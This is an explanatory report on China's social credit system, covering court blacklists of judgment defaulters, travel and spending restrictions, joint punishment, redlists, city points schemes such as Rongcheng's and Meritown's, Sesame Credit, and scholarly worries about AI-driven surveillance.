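Some Chinese scholars also worry that social rating could turn into surveillance. In October 2026, Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate at Sichuan University's law school, published a study in the *Journal of Sichuan Normal University* on combining such ratings with AI, big data and predictive algorithms. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) summarises the study, drawing on a report in the South China Morning Post.

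Lin describes rating systems that turn what people do online and offline into scores, which authorities use to assess risks and predict behaviour. He thinks AI could make government agencies more efficient and help them identify what citizens need. One of his examples is a platform in Anhui province that uses shared databases to find people on low incomes so they can receive welfare.

Lin's main concern is that these ratings can harm people without formally punishing them. Even if a rating doesn't appear to change a person's legal rights, it can affect how they are treated when they seek health care, a loan or a place on a government programme. If the data are poor or the model is badly designed, the rating will be unfair, and the person may not be able to find out why. Lin warns that without strict data rules and strong oversight, detailed profiles built from people's digital traces could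 turn a tool for managing risk into one for monitoring behaviour.

Lin makes a legal argument about where these systems could lead and doesn't measure how many authorities already use them. He acknowledges that only a limited number of cities rate their residents' behaviour. In 2021, MERICS found that the city schemes used little behavioural data and relied mainly on digitised administrative documents. That may have changed, because the State Council called in 2025 for government services to gradually introduce AI. The Anhui platform shows that authorities can already combine databases to pick out individuals, although it does so to help those people.

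The March 2025 guidelines ban the use of private or non-credit information to evaluate individuals, which is an obstacle to what Lin fears. But the central authorities could weaken the ban without passing a new law, by issuing a policy document that widens what counts as credit information.

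## Blacklists and the penalties attached to them

China's best-known blacklist is the list of judgment defaulters. The Supreme People's Court launched it on 1 October 2013 because so many people were ignoring court judgments. In cases closed between 2008 and 2012 where the losing party had property, more than 70 per cent of the losers evaded or resisted enforcement, sometimes violently. Cao (2018) reported in *Pressure builds for court losers to obey verdicts* that unenforced rulings were also the most common public complaint after a lawsuit.

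### From judgment to listing

Suppose again that a court has ordered a builder to repay a loan. If the builder misses the deadline, the lender can ask the court to enforce the judgment. The court then sends the builder an enforcement notice with a date for payment, an order to declare their assets and a warning that they could end up on the list.

The court also looks for the builder's money. When the list began, the big state-owned banks had already agreed to help courts trace, freeze and transfer money in debtors' accounts, according to SHINE's *China to publish blacklist for defaults on judgments*. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) reports that courts now work with more than ten agencies, including the police, the central bank and the aviation regulator, to find defaulters and their assets. The blacklist is for debtors whose wealth the court cannot reach, so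 if the court finds and freezes enough to cover the loan, it does not need to list the builder for refusing to pay.

Failing to pay is not enough for a listing. The debtor must also have behaved dishonestly, as China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) explains. The Supreme People's Court's rules, amended in 2017, recognise six kinds of conduct:

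- refusing to pay despite being able to
- obstructing enforcement with forged evidence, violence or threats
- evading enforcement through sham lawsuits or by hiding or transferring property
- breaking the rules on declaring assets
- breaking an order against high spending
- refusing without good reason to carry out a settlement reached during enforcement

Only the first of these depends directly on whether the builder can pay. Under the rules, a debtor with very little money could be listed for ignoring the order to declare it. In its March 2026 work report, the Supreme People's Court said that courts do not list debtors who really have no assets to seize. That should prevent most such cases, if judges follow it.

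The lender can ask the court to list a debtor, or the court can decide to do so itself. Courts may not list children. They can delay listing a debtor who is willing to pay and has some prospect of doing so; guidance from 2019 suggests a delay of one to three months.

Once the court lists the builder, anyone can look up the entry online. It gives the builder's name, age, sex and identity number, along with what they owe and what they did wrong. Some courts have also shown defaulters on cinema screens before films and on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and have had phone companies play callers a message saying that the person they are ringing is a defaulter.

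When a debtor pays, the court must delete the blacklist entry within three working days. It must also do so if the creditor requests deletion and the court agrees, or if repeated searches after the enforcement case has closed find no assets to seize. Otherwise, a listing for obstruction, evasion or breaking a court order in the case lasts two years, and the court can add up to three more in serious cases. A listing for simply refusing to pay has no fixed end.

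### The order against high spending

The travel ban comes from a separate court order that restricts high spending. A court can issue one as soon as the builder misses the payment date in the enforcement notice, without finding that the builder could have paid or acted in bad faith, so the ban may fall on someone who simply has no money. Courts must issue this order against everyone on the defaulter list, but they also issue it against people who are not on it.

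The order rules out flights, the better class of sleeping berth and every seat on the fastest trains, whose numbers begin with G. On other high-speed trains it rules out first class, which leaves the debtor second-class seats there and most places on ordinary trains. It also covers:

- smart hotels, nightclubs and golf
- holidays
- buying property
- cars that the debtor does not need for work
- expensive insurance
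- fees at high-priced private schools

The reasoning is that money a debtor would spend on these things should go to the creditor. This makes good sense for golf, but less for a train ticket that would take an indebted builder to a paying job.

A debtor can ask the court to lift the travel restrictions for up to a month for an emergency, such as medical treatment or a family funeral. Some debtors abuse this. The court's work report mentions one who got an exemption by claiming to need a doctor and then went abroad to gamble. The authorities prosecuted the debtor.

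A builder on the defaulter list will also have trouble winning public contracts, getting subsidies or borrowing from a bank. Under the company law in force since July 2024, anyone a court has listed over a large personal debt cannot be a company director or senior manager.

### How many people are on the list

Courts made 2.34 million new listings in 2025 and removed 2.67 million through credit repair, according to the state newspaper Economic Daily. Both figures count listings, and one person can have several. In July 2018, for example, the list contained 7.89 million cases but only 4.4 million people.

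The list had 2.46 million new listings in 2024, down 23.4 per cent on the year before, and 2.82 million removals, according to an article that the brokerage Webull reposted. The number of people on the list fell that year for the first time. It fell again in 2025, by 5.2 per cent, according to the court's work report.

The decline has slowed since. In the first nine months of 2026, courts added 1.04 per cent fewer people to the blacklist than in the same period of 2025, according to the Supreme People's Court's data. But new enforcement cases rose by 10.17 per cent, so courts added about 10 per cent fewer people per case. This fits the court's explanation that judges now take more care to separate debtors who won't pay from those who can't, but not the idea that fewer people are failing to pay their debts.

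The number of people removed from the blacklist is a poor measure of how many paid, because courts also remove people whose creditors agreed to it and people who turned out to have nothing. Removals through credit repair fell by about 5 per cent in 2025.

Very few defaulters go to prison. In 2025, courts convicted 4,461 people of refusing to carry out a judgment, about one for every 500 new listings.

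### How one finding leads to many penalties

Joint punishment starts when a court or agency puts its list on the national platform. Other bodies check the list against their own records and apply whatever penalties they have the power to impose. They rely on the court or agency to have decided each case correctly and do not review it themselves.

The scheme for judgment defaulters took its full form in January 2016, when 44 central bodies signed a memorandum setting out 55 penalties. Agencies then signed dozens of similar agreements for other violators, such as tax evaders and polluters. But the memoranda were agreements between agencies, and some of their penalties had little basis in law.

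Authorities are still creating new lists. The National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers, has had a list of serious violators since 1 October 2026. It covers people and companies that obtained loans by fraud or licences by deception or bribery, as well as financial institutions that lost their licences as a punishment. The regulator must warn those it intends to list and hear their defence. Those listed can apply for early removal after a year if they meet three conditions.

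In Economic Information Daily, Dong Ximiao, chief economist at the consumer lender Merchants Union, argues that joint punishment is the core of this new list because it makes the consequences of serious dishonesty much worse. Dong also thinks the narrow grounds for listing and the right to a defence guard against excessive punishment, but wants clearer definitions and better coordination between agencies. Lou Feipeng, a researcher at the Postal Savings Bank of China, expects listed people who work in finance to have their careers restricted for life. That would be severe, since people can apply to end a listing after a year, but it could happen if employers remember the listing or keep their own copy.

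### The national list of permitted penalties

China's central authorities have tried to limit joint punishment with a national list of penalties. The NDRC and the central bank issued the first edition in December 2021, together with the catalogue of public credit information. The list contains 14 kinds of penalty and sets out whom each one applies to, its legal or policy basis and which body may impose it. Agencies may not create other penalties that take away rights or add duties. Local authorities can add a penalty only if a local regulation provides for it.

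The penalties fall into three groups. The harshest take away rights, for example by banning someone from an industry, a management post, high spending or travel abroad. The second group withholds advantages, such as subsidies, or increases supervision, for example through more inspections. Private bodies choose whether to impose the third group. A bank, for example, may decide to lend less to a blacklisted company.

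The entries are fairly specific. For example, the one that allows the authorities to bar people from entering or returning to education applies to people who evade military service, not to defaulters in general.

This stops a county from inventing a penalty for people it finds troublesome, or at least gives those people grounds to object. It helps the builder much less. The penalties for judgment defaulters were already based on court rules and laws, so nearly all of them are on the list. Agencies also don't have to choose between penalties, so if ten apply to the builder, they can impose all ten, even when two or three would have been enough to make the builder pay.

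### Unruly passengers and serious violators

Since May 2018 China has also banned people from travelling for misconduct on planes and trains, and it lists them separately from people banned over debt. A passenger who makes a false bomb threat, attacks the crew, uses forged documents or smokes on a plane can be banned from flying for a year. People who smoke on a high-speed train, sell tickets illegally or persistently dodge fares can be banned from trains for 180 days. Before a ban starts, the authorities publish the passenger's name and allow seven working days for objections.

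These bans are more closely related to the offence than most joint punishments are. An airline has an obvious reason not to carry somebody who hit a flight attendant. But the 2018 rules also extended the travel bans to people who had not misbehaved on board, such as tax evaders and securities offenders who could pay what they owed but had not. The ban is used to put pressure on them, as it is with the builder.

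Market regulators, who supervise most ordinary businesses, keep two lists. The milder one, the list of abnormal operations, is for companies that have, for example, not filed an annual report or cannot be found at their registered address. The other is for serious violators. The bakery from the earlier example, fined for using a banned additive, could go on this second list if its penalty was heavy enough. Under the 2021 rules, a listing lasted three years unless the company was removed early. A listed company faced more inspections, could not receive honours, and could no longer get a permit faster by making a pledge in place of paperwork. New rules replaced these in July 2026.

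Beijing's market regulator now takes up to two working days after accepting a company's application to remove it from the abnormal list, and up to seven to remove it from the serious list, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *285,000 Businesses in Beijing Have Completed Credit Repair This Year* (2026).

### Redlists and their benefits

Redlists work in the same way but with rewards. The tax authority, for example, gives an A grade to companies with good records and publishes their names. Tax offices then deal with these companies faster, and other agencies can inspect them less often or accept their applications while a minor document is still missing. Under a similar scheme, customs checks fewer of the goods of trusted traders. Individuals can benefit too. A 2016 plan promised outstanding young volunteers help with things like finding work and starting a business.

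The national list of rewards from November 2026 is a counterpart to the list of penalties. Most rewards are harmless. Spending less time inspecting a well-run factory, for example, gives an inspector more time for a dangerous one. But rewards can hurt other companies when they are competing for something limited. If a bidder gets extra points in a public tender for being on a redlist, a rival with a clean record but no honours may lose the contract.

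### Executives and children

Penalties often apply to people who do not owe the money themselves. If a company fails to pay a judgment, the order restricting high spending also covers its legal representative, the managers responsible for the debt and whoever actually controls the company. Without this rule, the owner of an indebted company could keep flying first class at the company's expense.

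The rule can also affect people with little say over the debt, since a legal representative may be an employee who agreed to put their name on the forms. They must apply to the court for permission to spend their own money on private matters. In 2019 guidance, the Supreme People's Court told judges not to put legal representatives and managers on the defaulter list for a company's debt, but the spending order still applies to them.

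Luo Yonghao, the founder of the phone maker Smartisan, came under such an order in November 2019 because the company owed money to a supplier. He later earned much of the money to pay off the company's debts by selling goods on livestreams, which he could do without flying.

Defaulters are banned from paying for expensive private schools, on the reasoning that parents who can afford high fees can afford to pay their creditors. Their children can still attend state schools, but may have to leave their school and friends in the middle of the year.

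Some institutions seem to have gone beyond the rule. In July 2018 Chinese media reported that a man in Zhejiang province had quickly repaid about 200,000 yuan after a university warned that it might not admit his son because of the debt. The rules on high spending gave the university no clear basis for this. Pressure through relatives is tempting because a parent who would put up with slow trains for years may not be willing to risk a child's education.

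### Language protests and quarantine

Officials can also use blacklists to enforce something other than a debt. In August 2020 the government of Inner Mongolia, a region in northern China with a large ethnic Mongolian minority, announced that Mandarin would replace Mongolian as the teaching language in three school subjects. Many parents kept their children at home in protest, and the authorities threatened to blacklist the parents.

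Parents in China are legally required to send their children to school, so officials could present the threat of blacklisting as ordinary law enforcement. But these parents objected to a change in language policy, not to schooling itself. It is unclear how many of them, if any, the authorities blacklisted. The threat alone may have been enough, since a parent with a business loan or a government job had a lot to lose and could avoid blacklisting by giving in.

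The use of blacklists during the Covid-19 pandemic is easier to defend. In February 2020, Shanghai's legislature decided that the city's credit platform would record people who hid their contact with a patient or evaded quarantine, in addition to any ordinary punishment. Such people could infect others, and officials had to act fast. But a credit record is an odd tool for this, because it affects people only when they next want a loan or a permit, which may be long after the danger of infection has passed, while a fine or detention takes effect at once. Some cities also used blacklists for much more than quarantine violations. Anqing, for example, blacklisted a person for posting a video of an ambulance.

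Both episodes came before the stricter guidelines of December 2020. A city that tried the same thing today would need a basis for it in the national catalogue and the national penalty list, or in a local regulation. These requirements offer little protection to parents in a dispute like the one in Inner Mongolia, because the central government supports the language policy and can change both the catalogue and the penalty list.

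### Unpaid judgments against ruined debtors

The main argument for joint punishment is that a court judgment is worthless to the winner if the loser can ignore it. Someone who has hidden their money with relatives or in a friend's company has little to fear from a court that can only seize what it finds. Restrictions on travel, borrowing and public contracts make life unpleasant for that person even if the court never finds the money. The people waiting to be paid are often not rich, and include migrant workers whose employers kept their wages and small suppliers whose customers never paid them.

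According to China Services Info's *top court vows more pressure on defaulters*, 3.51 million defaulters had complied with judgments by early 2019, and the share of judgments that the losing party carried out voluntarily rose from 45 per cent in 2015 to 57 per cent in 2017. It is unclear how much of this improvement the blacklist caused, since the courts also became much better at finding bank accounts over the same years.

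In the first nine months of 2026, courts recovered 49.48 per cent of the sums at stake in enforcement and fully completed 39.66 per cent of the cases. Harsher restrictions will not recover the rest if many of the remaining debtors have nothing, so the shortfall supports strong penalties less than it might seem to.

Tax debts show a similar pattern. Tax authorities stopped publishing the names of 12,028 serious violators in the first nine months of 2026, but only 1,219 came off the list early by paying what they owed, according to Liu (2026), in *1,219 Serious Tax Violators Have Repaired Their Credit This Year*. They paid the treasury 1.355 billion yuan in total, or about 1.1 million yuan each, and could then borrow and bid for contracts without restriction. About nine in ten left the list some other way, most of them probably because their listing period had ended. Some will have been shell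 companies with no money and no plans to do business again, so a ban on bidding would not affect them.

Critics object that the penalties are disproportionate and often unrelated to the offence. A ban on flying, unlike a fine, is the same whether someone owes 20,000 yuan or 20 million. Each agency also decides its penalties separately, so nobody plans their combined effect.

The penalties can also stop a debtor from earning the money to repay a debt. A builder who cannot bid for public work, borrow to buy materials or travel quickly to a site will find it harder to repay a loan, so the lender loses too. Chinese officials partly accept this. Beijing Youth Daily describes companies that could not complete a court-approved restructuring because of their negative records, but could not get the records removed until they had restructured. Beijing now hides the records while such a company carries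 out its plan.

Individuals have fewer ways out of debt than companies. China's bankruptcy law covers companies, and only a few places let a person go bankrupt. In Shenzhen, the first debtor to go through personal liquidation had their remaining debts cancelled after four years of supervised repayment. Courts in Xiamen opened 11 personal bankruptcy cases in the first four months after the city's rules took effect. Elsewhere, a court may take a debtor who has lost everything off the defaulter list, but the debtor will still owe the money.

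The court's work report gives an example of a gentler approach. A food supply company in Anhui province faced enforcement over a debt of 9 million yuan. The court thought the company could recover, so it helped the two sides reach a settlement and let the company keep trading. The company repaid the full amount on time. If it had lost its customers and its bank, the creditor might never have been paid. But the court chose this example itself, so it does not prove that leniency usually works, and a dishonest company could have used the extra time to move its assets.

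Whether these penalties are justified depends largely on whether a judge can tell debtors who won't pay from those who can't. There is a strong case for blacklisting someone who is hiding money, and a ban on luxury spending is a fairly mild way to press them. But the same measures punish people who have nothing for being poor, and make them less likely to repay. Since 2024 the courts have moved towards this distinction by listing fewer people, but a judge can still impose an order against high spending on a debtor who simply cannot pay.

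## Scores for individual residents, municipal and commercial

A debtor goes on the defaulter list because of one unpaid judgment. Dozens of Chinese cities also score individual residents on their broader conduct, adding points for good deeds and deducting them for offences.

Cities calculate the scores in two main ways. Some start every adult with the same number of points, and officials add or deduct points according to a published table. Others ask residents to sign up through an app, and a statistical model calculates a score from the city's records about them. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, compared schemes of both kinds and found the tables much easier for residents to understand, because they can look up how many points each act adds or deducts.

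### Rongcheng's table of points

Suining county was an early user of the points table, and its scheme caused an outcry in 2010. Residents started with 1,000 points, and 29 listed acts changed the total by 10 to 100 points. They lost 50 points for a traffic violation and 100 for spreading misinformation. The county printed names, addresses and scores on the front page of the local newspaper. *Trust is good, control is better* found that officials kept the scheme going, removed some of the deductions and did not tell the media which ones, although English-language accounts usually say that the county closed it.

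Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, became the best-known example of municipal scoring. In 2018 an office of eight people ran its scheme for about 740,000 adults. Everyone, including migrant workers, started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose points in more than 200 ways, according to the South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China’s social credit system*. The city then graded residents from AAA to D.

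Much of the recording was done on paper. In the village of Jiakuang Majia, the South China Morning Post followed Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers". Yang walked around each day writing down what neighbours had done for the community, and had no time left for farming. At the end of the month Yang added up the points on an old calculator and put red stars and flags next to villagers' names on a public noticeboard.

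Yang's entries and the city's penalty for a traffic ticket are enough to work out how an imaginary villager's score would change over a year, at the rates of 2018 and early 2019.

| Event | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 1,000 |
| Gives the village a television worth 3,000 yuan | +30 | 1,030 |
| Spends eight hours installing a basketball hoop | +2 | 1,032 |
| Has a son serving with the army in Tibet | +10 | 1,042 |
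| Gets a traffic ticket | −5 | 1,037 |

If the village's points count in full towards the city score, the television makes up for six traffic tickets. At the rate for the basketball hoop, a villager who could not afford a television would have to work 120 hours to earn the same 30 points. The points for the son's posting would make up for two tickets, although the villager did nothing to earn them.

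At that time a low score could bring penalties. MERICS's *Central Planning, Local Experiments* (2017) reports that the city of Rongcheng deducted points and punished people for littering and jaywalking, among other things, while caring for elderly parents brought good grades and benefits. Deducting points for jaywalking did not require facial recognition.

Starting scores varied between cities. Taicang, a smaller city under Suzhou's administration, started its residents at 100 points in its trial *Measures for the Management of Loucheng Credit Points* (2019). Most entries added or subtracted points, but a few, such as being on the court's defaulter list, put a person straight into the penalised class whatever their total. A resident with years of volunteering could therefore be placed in that class over one unpaid judgment.

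Chen and Grossklags report that residents of Changde, in central China, gain 20 points for a charitable donation and lose 30 for smoking where it is banned. Yiwu, in the east, gives two points for a donation of 3,000 to 10,000 yuan, three for a larger one and none for a smaller one. A shop assistant who donates 2,000 yuan therefore earns no points, even if that is half a month's pay.

### Model-based scores in Fuzhou, Xiamen and Suzhou

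Xiamen and Fuzhou, two large cities in Fujian province on the south-east coast, introduced scores in April and June 2018. Xiamen named its score after the egret and Fuzhou after jasmine. Researchers from Digital Asia Hub, a Hong Kong think tank, visited both cities in the spring of 2019 and interviewed the officials in charge.

Both scores run from 0 to 1,000. In Fuzhou a resident gets 500 points for signing up, and the other 500 depend on their record. The data come from government departments, public bodies and state-owned companies, more than 630 of them in Fuzhou. They include:

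- basic facts such as education, occupation and marital status
- honours and contributions to public welfare
- overdue loans and utility bills
- breaches of the law

Neither Xiamen nor Fuzhou used data from private companies, so online shopping and social media posts did not affect residents' scores. Xiamen adapted the model behind the American FICO credit score, with different variables, while Fuzhou built its own model with six variables. Neither city used machine learning in 2019, though both governments said they were working on it.

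The apps showed residents only the names of the variables and a line describing each, and some descriptions were very vague. One of Fuzhou's variables was how conscientious a person was at work, and the researchers could not find out how the city measured it. Officials referred people with questions about their data to a telephone helpline. Public data also leave out much of what people in private companies do, so the model has more data on a teacher in a state school than on a shop worker.

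Fuzhou published a list of nearly 50 offences, with deductions ranging from 5 points for a minor offence to 150 for an extreme one. The city deducted points only after the body that had charged the person sent the record to the city's credit platform.

The benefits depend on thresholds, so the same small deduction can matter to one person but not another. In 2019 a Fuzhou resident with at least 686 points got 20 per cent off each subway ride, and anyone above 683 could use an express queue at one district's government service office, which often halved the wait. Someone with 690 points who lost 5 for a minor offence would fall to 685 and pay full fare on the subway, but could still use the express queue. If they lost 10, they would lose both benefits. Someone with 550 points would lose neither, because they did not qualify for either.

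Officials in both cities told the researchers that they had no plans to punish people with low scores, because the law gave them no basis for it. A resident who broke the law faced the ordinary penalty and lost the benefits, but nothing more. The express queue is slightly harder to call a harmless bonus, because an office with the same number of staff can only serve some people faster by making others wait longer.

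Few people took much notice of the scores. Fuzhou had 1.7 million registered users, between a fifth and a quarter of its population, and Xiamen had 210,059, or about 5 per cent. About 64 per cent of Fuzhou's users and 53 per cent of Xiamen's had claimed a benefit. Several users in Fuzhou said they had a score only because it came with the app they used to ride the subway. In Xiamen, the researchers met nobody outside the library who had heard of the score. The library was popular because residents with good scores could borrow books without a deposit, and more than 55,000 had done so. The same author later wrote for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, that officials hoped to get more agencies to accept the scores.

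Suzhou's "Osmanthus" score, one of the earliest in the country, is similar but only goes up to 200. It covers basic information, social security payments and entries on blacklists and redlists. At first it also counted hours of volunteering and the amount of blood donated, which later proved controversial. Residents check their score by scanning an identity card at a terminal, and can use it for cheaper public transport or tickets to tourist sites. There was talk of letting drivers for the ride-hailing company DiDi see a passenger's score before accepting a trip, but *Trust is good, control is better* found no sign that this happened.

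It is less clear that people in Suzhou could choose whether to have a score. Caixin Global's *Social Credit Scores as an ‘Everything Bucket’* (2019) described the schemes spreading from Suzhou to Xiamen as tracking every adult resident. Chen and Grossklags also treat participation in city schemes as compulsory, but people in Fuzhou and Xiamen had to sign up. Both may be true if a city calculates a score for everyone and shows it only to those who ask. If a scheme only gives rewards, whether scoring is optional matters mainly for privacy.

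### The rules of "Meritown"

The sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas have made the closest study of a points table, in a city they call "Meritown" to hide its identity. Stanford SCCEI's *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a summary of their 2024 article, describes Meritown as a county-level city of one million people in north-east China. Its scheme tracks a wider range of behaviour than any other in the country, and officials treat it as a national model.

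Liu and Rona-Tas worked mainly from the city's 2019 regulation, which contains the full scoring table, and from 45 other local policy documents. Between 2019 and 2022 they also observed three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. They looked up each scored act in two databases of Chinese laws and regulations to find out how far the table went beyond the law.

Every adult in Meritown has a score tied to their identity number. It starts at 1,000 points, which is an A on a scale of eight levels from AAA to D. The scoring table has 389 rules, 124 for rewards and 265 for penalties. Traffic police and banks supply some of the data, and staff of village and residential committees report everyday matters such as how people dispose of their rubbish. Residents at AAA get benefits such as a discount on heating bills, while those at D face police monitoring. People can appeal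 against their score online.

Existing laws and regulations already penalised 66 per cent of the punishable acts, so for these the score added a second consequence to a fine or a conviction. The law did not cover the other third or so, and the city had in effect created new offences by listing these acts in a table.

The table also contains 71 severe offences that lower a person's grade at once, whatever their points. A conviction for drunk driving, for example, takes someone from AAA to B. The law already covered 83 per cent of these offences. The largest group, a quarter of the total, was political, and 67 per cent of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which runs the scoring scheme. Petitioning is a legal way for Chinese citizens to complain to the authorities, but local officials often discourage it, and in Meritown it could lower a resident's grade.

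Scoring all conduct in points produces some strange equivalents. A resident loses 50 points for abusing a family member and gains 50 for 300 hours of volunteering, so the volunteering cancels out the abuse. The deduction is the same whatever the person intended and however serious the abuse was, though a court would consider both.

Points tables are also easy to change. When the city ran a campaign for civic engagement, it added more rewards for volunteering. During the pandemic it quickly began deducting 10 points for not wearing a mask and awarding 100 for helping with disease control. A legislature would have needed much longer. Local officials like points tables partly because they can change them so quickly, but this also adds to the danger for residents.

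### Who gained and lost points

Most of Meritown's rules, 81 per cent of the rewards and 67 per cent of the penalties, apply to everyone. The rest apply only to particular groups, especially government employees and soldiers, who have more ways to earn and lose points. Civil servants can lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public. Teachers in state schools lose 20 points for private tutoring, and the head of a company that goes bankrupt can lose 50.

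Ordinary residents rely on small rewards, such as 2 points for 10 hours of volunteering, and find it hard to reach AAA. Rural residents do worst. Liu and Rona-Tas found that they faced 28 per cent of penalties, compared with 12 per cent for urban residents, and had 6 per cent of the opportunities for rewards, compared with 48 per cent. Since most rules apply to everybody, these shares presumably cover only the rules that distinguish between rural and urban residents.

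These figures describe the rules, which can offer benefits that some people never manage to use. *Moral Digital Governance on the Ground*, a paper presented in August 2026, describes some of what happens in practice. It studies a scheme in a northern city it calls Longshan, using 2.36 million records of participation from 2019 to 2023, 135 interviews and ten months of observation between 2023 and 2025.

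Longshan has a community track with low scores and a city track with high ones. Most residents take part only occasionally, on the community track, and their scores stay low. The highest scorers are *dama*, middle-aged and older women with plenty of free time and good connections to the scheme's organisers. Party members with jobs come second because they have less time. Street cleaners and maintenance workers who are retired or work freelance also have free time, and many have volunteered repeatedly, yet their scores are close to zero. The researchers attribute this mainly to their weak connections with the organisers, who apply the rules flexibly.

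The last finding counts against the claim that points tables are objective. Two people who do similar work for the community can end up with very different scores because one of them knows the person who records the points.

### How officials and residents treated the scores

Liu's dissertation on Meritown, *Governing Everything*, follows the data from collection to use. The city lacked the staff to watch a million people, so agencies produced data only about certain groups and for selected purposes. Their choices also depended on what their superiors would see as good government. Liu compares the resulting picture of society to a zoo, where the animals are real but the setting is controlled.

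*Metricocracy* (2025), a talk by Liu based on fieldwork inside the social credit bureaucracy, describes widespread fabrication of data. Junior officials and residents kept up an elaborate performance together, though they admitted in private that it was pointless. Residents also disputed the official meaning of the scores or gave them meanings of their own. Liu thinks the scheme survives because it helps officials win promotion.

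This strong claim rests on what one researcher saw and heard, but it fits with other evidence. In Rongcheng, Yang spent whole days recording good deeds, while few people on the streets of the city centre, 15 minutes away, had heard of the scheme. *Trust is good, control is better* reports that the central bodies that rank cities encouraged points schemes, which gave local leaders a reason to have one whether or not residents used it. Chen and Grossklags found little emphasis on personal scores in the 2022 ranking indicators, so this incentive may have weakened.

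If Liu is right, a Meritown score is a poor measure of trustworthiness, yet it can still hurt residents. An invented record of volunteering does them no harm, but they can lose their grade if an official chooses to record a petition they really made.

### What changed after the ban on penalties

In 2019 the NDRC ordered that local points schemes could offer incentives but not impose penalties, according to The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* Chinese lawyers had objected that "credit" was coming to mean any behaviour officials disliked, even eating on the subway. By May 2022, MERICS reported that cities had either ended the pilot schemes that tried to steer behaviour beyond what the law required or made them voluntary.

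The trial scheme in Nanyang, a city in Henan province, is an example of one designed under the new policy. The official explanation of the city's *Measures for the Management of Personal Credit Points* states the principle of "only incentives, no punishment". The city may not use a low score to deny anyone basic public services or legal rights. It also may not collect information on residents' religion, genes, fingerprints, blood type or illnesses.

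The order stopped cities from punishing people for a low score, but cities could still deduct points. Meritown's deduction for not wearing a mask came after the order. A reward can also work much like a penalty when people depend on it. Public servants in Meritown have to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 they have been able to earn them only by volunteering. Those who don't volunteer are not officially punished, but they can't be promoted.

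Estimates of the number of schemes vary with the definition. Liu and Rona-Tas count 19 cities, out of about 330, with schemes that collect data on behaviour and combine rewards with punishments. Chen and Grossklags searched between February and May 2024 for personal scores of any kind and found 56, including one covering the whole province of Hainan. The schemes started between 2017 and 2022. Zhejiang province had 12 and Shandong 10, while the poorer west had hardly any.

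Some of the 56 schemes existed mostly in name. Chen and Grossklags could find no clear structure or scoring method in Hohhot, Anqing or Xianning. Hangzhou's Qianjiang score, by contrast, had more than five million registered users. In all four schemes that Chen and Grossklags examined closely, the authorities kept the weights of the indicators secret.

There is no equally thorough count for 2026. The central guidelines of March 2025 let local governments keep evaluating individuals to inform decisions about rewards, so schemes such as those in Fuzhou and Hangzhou are still allowed. Researchers were still observing Longshan's scheme in 2025. A few dozen schemes are probably running, with large differences in how many residents ever use them.

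In 2022 ten cities agreed to work towards recognising each other's scores, so that someone with a high score in one could claim benefits in another. This would be difficult because the cities use different scales and count different things. Chen and Grossklags point out that such a network could eventually serve many of the purposes of a national score without anyone creating one.

### Sesame Credit

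Sesame Credit is a commercial score that people also join by choice. Ant Financial, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay, launched it in January 2015 with a scale from 350 to 950. Officials in Fuzhou and Xiamen told Digital Asia Hub that it was the benchmark they wanted to match. Sesame Credit used machine learning and could draw on customers' purchases, payments and loans. Alipay had about 520 million users by 2017, roughly 75 times the population of Fuzhou, though not all of them activated the score.

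Ant sorted the data into five groups: credit history, ability to pay, personal details, behaviour as a customer and social connections. It did not publish the formula. In 2015 its technology director, Li Yingyun, told the magazine Caixin that someone who played video games for ten hours a day might count as idle, while someone who often bought nappies was probably a parent and therefore more responsible. He was illustrating how a company might read shopping data, and no published rule took points off gamers. Foreign journalists repeated the remark for years.

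A good score mostly saved people from paying deposits. Customers with a score above a threshold, often 600 or 650, could hire a bicycle, borrow a phone charger or check in to a hotel without a deposit. Those with lower scores paid one, as everyone had before. Hire companies wanted to know whether customers would return their bicycles, a much narrower question than whether they were good citizens.

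City governments found this model attractive. *State-Firm Co-production of China's Social Credit System*, a Berkeley dissertation, argues that the big technology companies designed features for rewarding "trustworthy" customers, which state institutions then tried to copy. Deposit-free library loans in Xiamen, for example, closely resemble deposit-free bicycle hire on Alipay.

### Sesame Credit and the courts

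Sesame Credit's clearest link to the state is the Supreme People's Court's list of defaulting debtors, which the court began sharing with the company in 2015. Sesame Credit lowered the scores of users on the list, who could then lose access to loans and other services. The court did not use Sesame Credit scores to compile the list.

The Berkeley dissertation describes similar partnerships, in which an e-commerce company and a news app worked with courts to evaluate, penalise and publicly shame defaulters. The companies gained business from these partnerships, partly because they received data that only the government had.

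The dissertation examines three large companies, in financial technology, ride-hailing and food delivery, that resisted orders from government bodies they thought lacked the authority to issue them. Instead of handing over all their customer data, the companies shared totals for passengers' unpaid fares, for example, or built a limited channel for officials to monitor food safety incidents. Hundreds of smaller companies won contracts to build databases and scoring platforms for provinces and cities.

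This evidence makes it unlikely that the government has automatic access to Sesame Credit's data. However, the evidence covers only some companies and some requests, and a company that can refuse a city office may be much less able to refuse the police or the central government.

### Why private scorers did not get licences

In 2015 the central bank allowed eight companies, including Sesame Credit, to prepare for personal credit business. Two years later Wan Cunzhi, the bank's official responsible for credit reporting, said that none of the eight met the standard. Each wanted to keep its customers' data within its own business, so none would have had a full picture of anyone's debts. They also had a conflict of interest, because a company that sells loans or goods has reasons to give its customers good scores. Wan also thought that some had misunderstood what credit meant, because they scored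 people on information that had little to do with borrowing.

The central bank put the eight companies into a joint venture, Baihang Credit, which received the first licence for a market-based personal credit bureau in February 2018. The National Internet Finance Association, an industry body set up under the central bank, took 36 per cent of the shares, and the eight companies took 8 per cent each. This kept the companies in the business without letting any one of them control it, but gave them little reason to contribute their most valuable data to a bureau that their rivals partly owned.

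A second bureau, Pudao Credit, got its licence in December 2020, with a state-owned financial group from Beijing as its largest shareholder. A third, Qiantang Credit, followed in 2024. Ant owns 35 per cent of it, the same share as a state-owned investment group from Zhejiang. Nine years after its own scoring service was supposed to become a licensed bureau, Ant has a stake in one but has to share control with the state.

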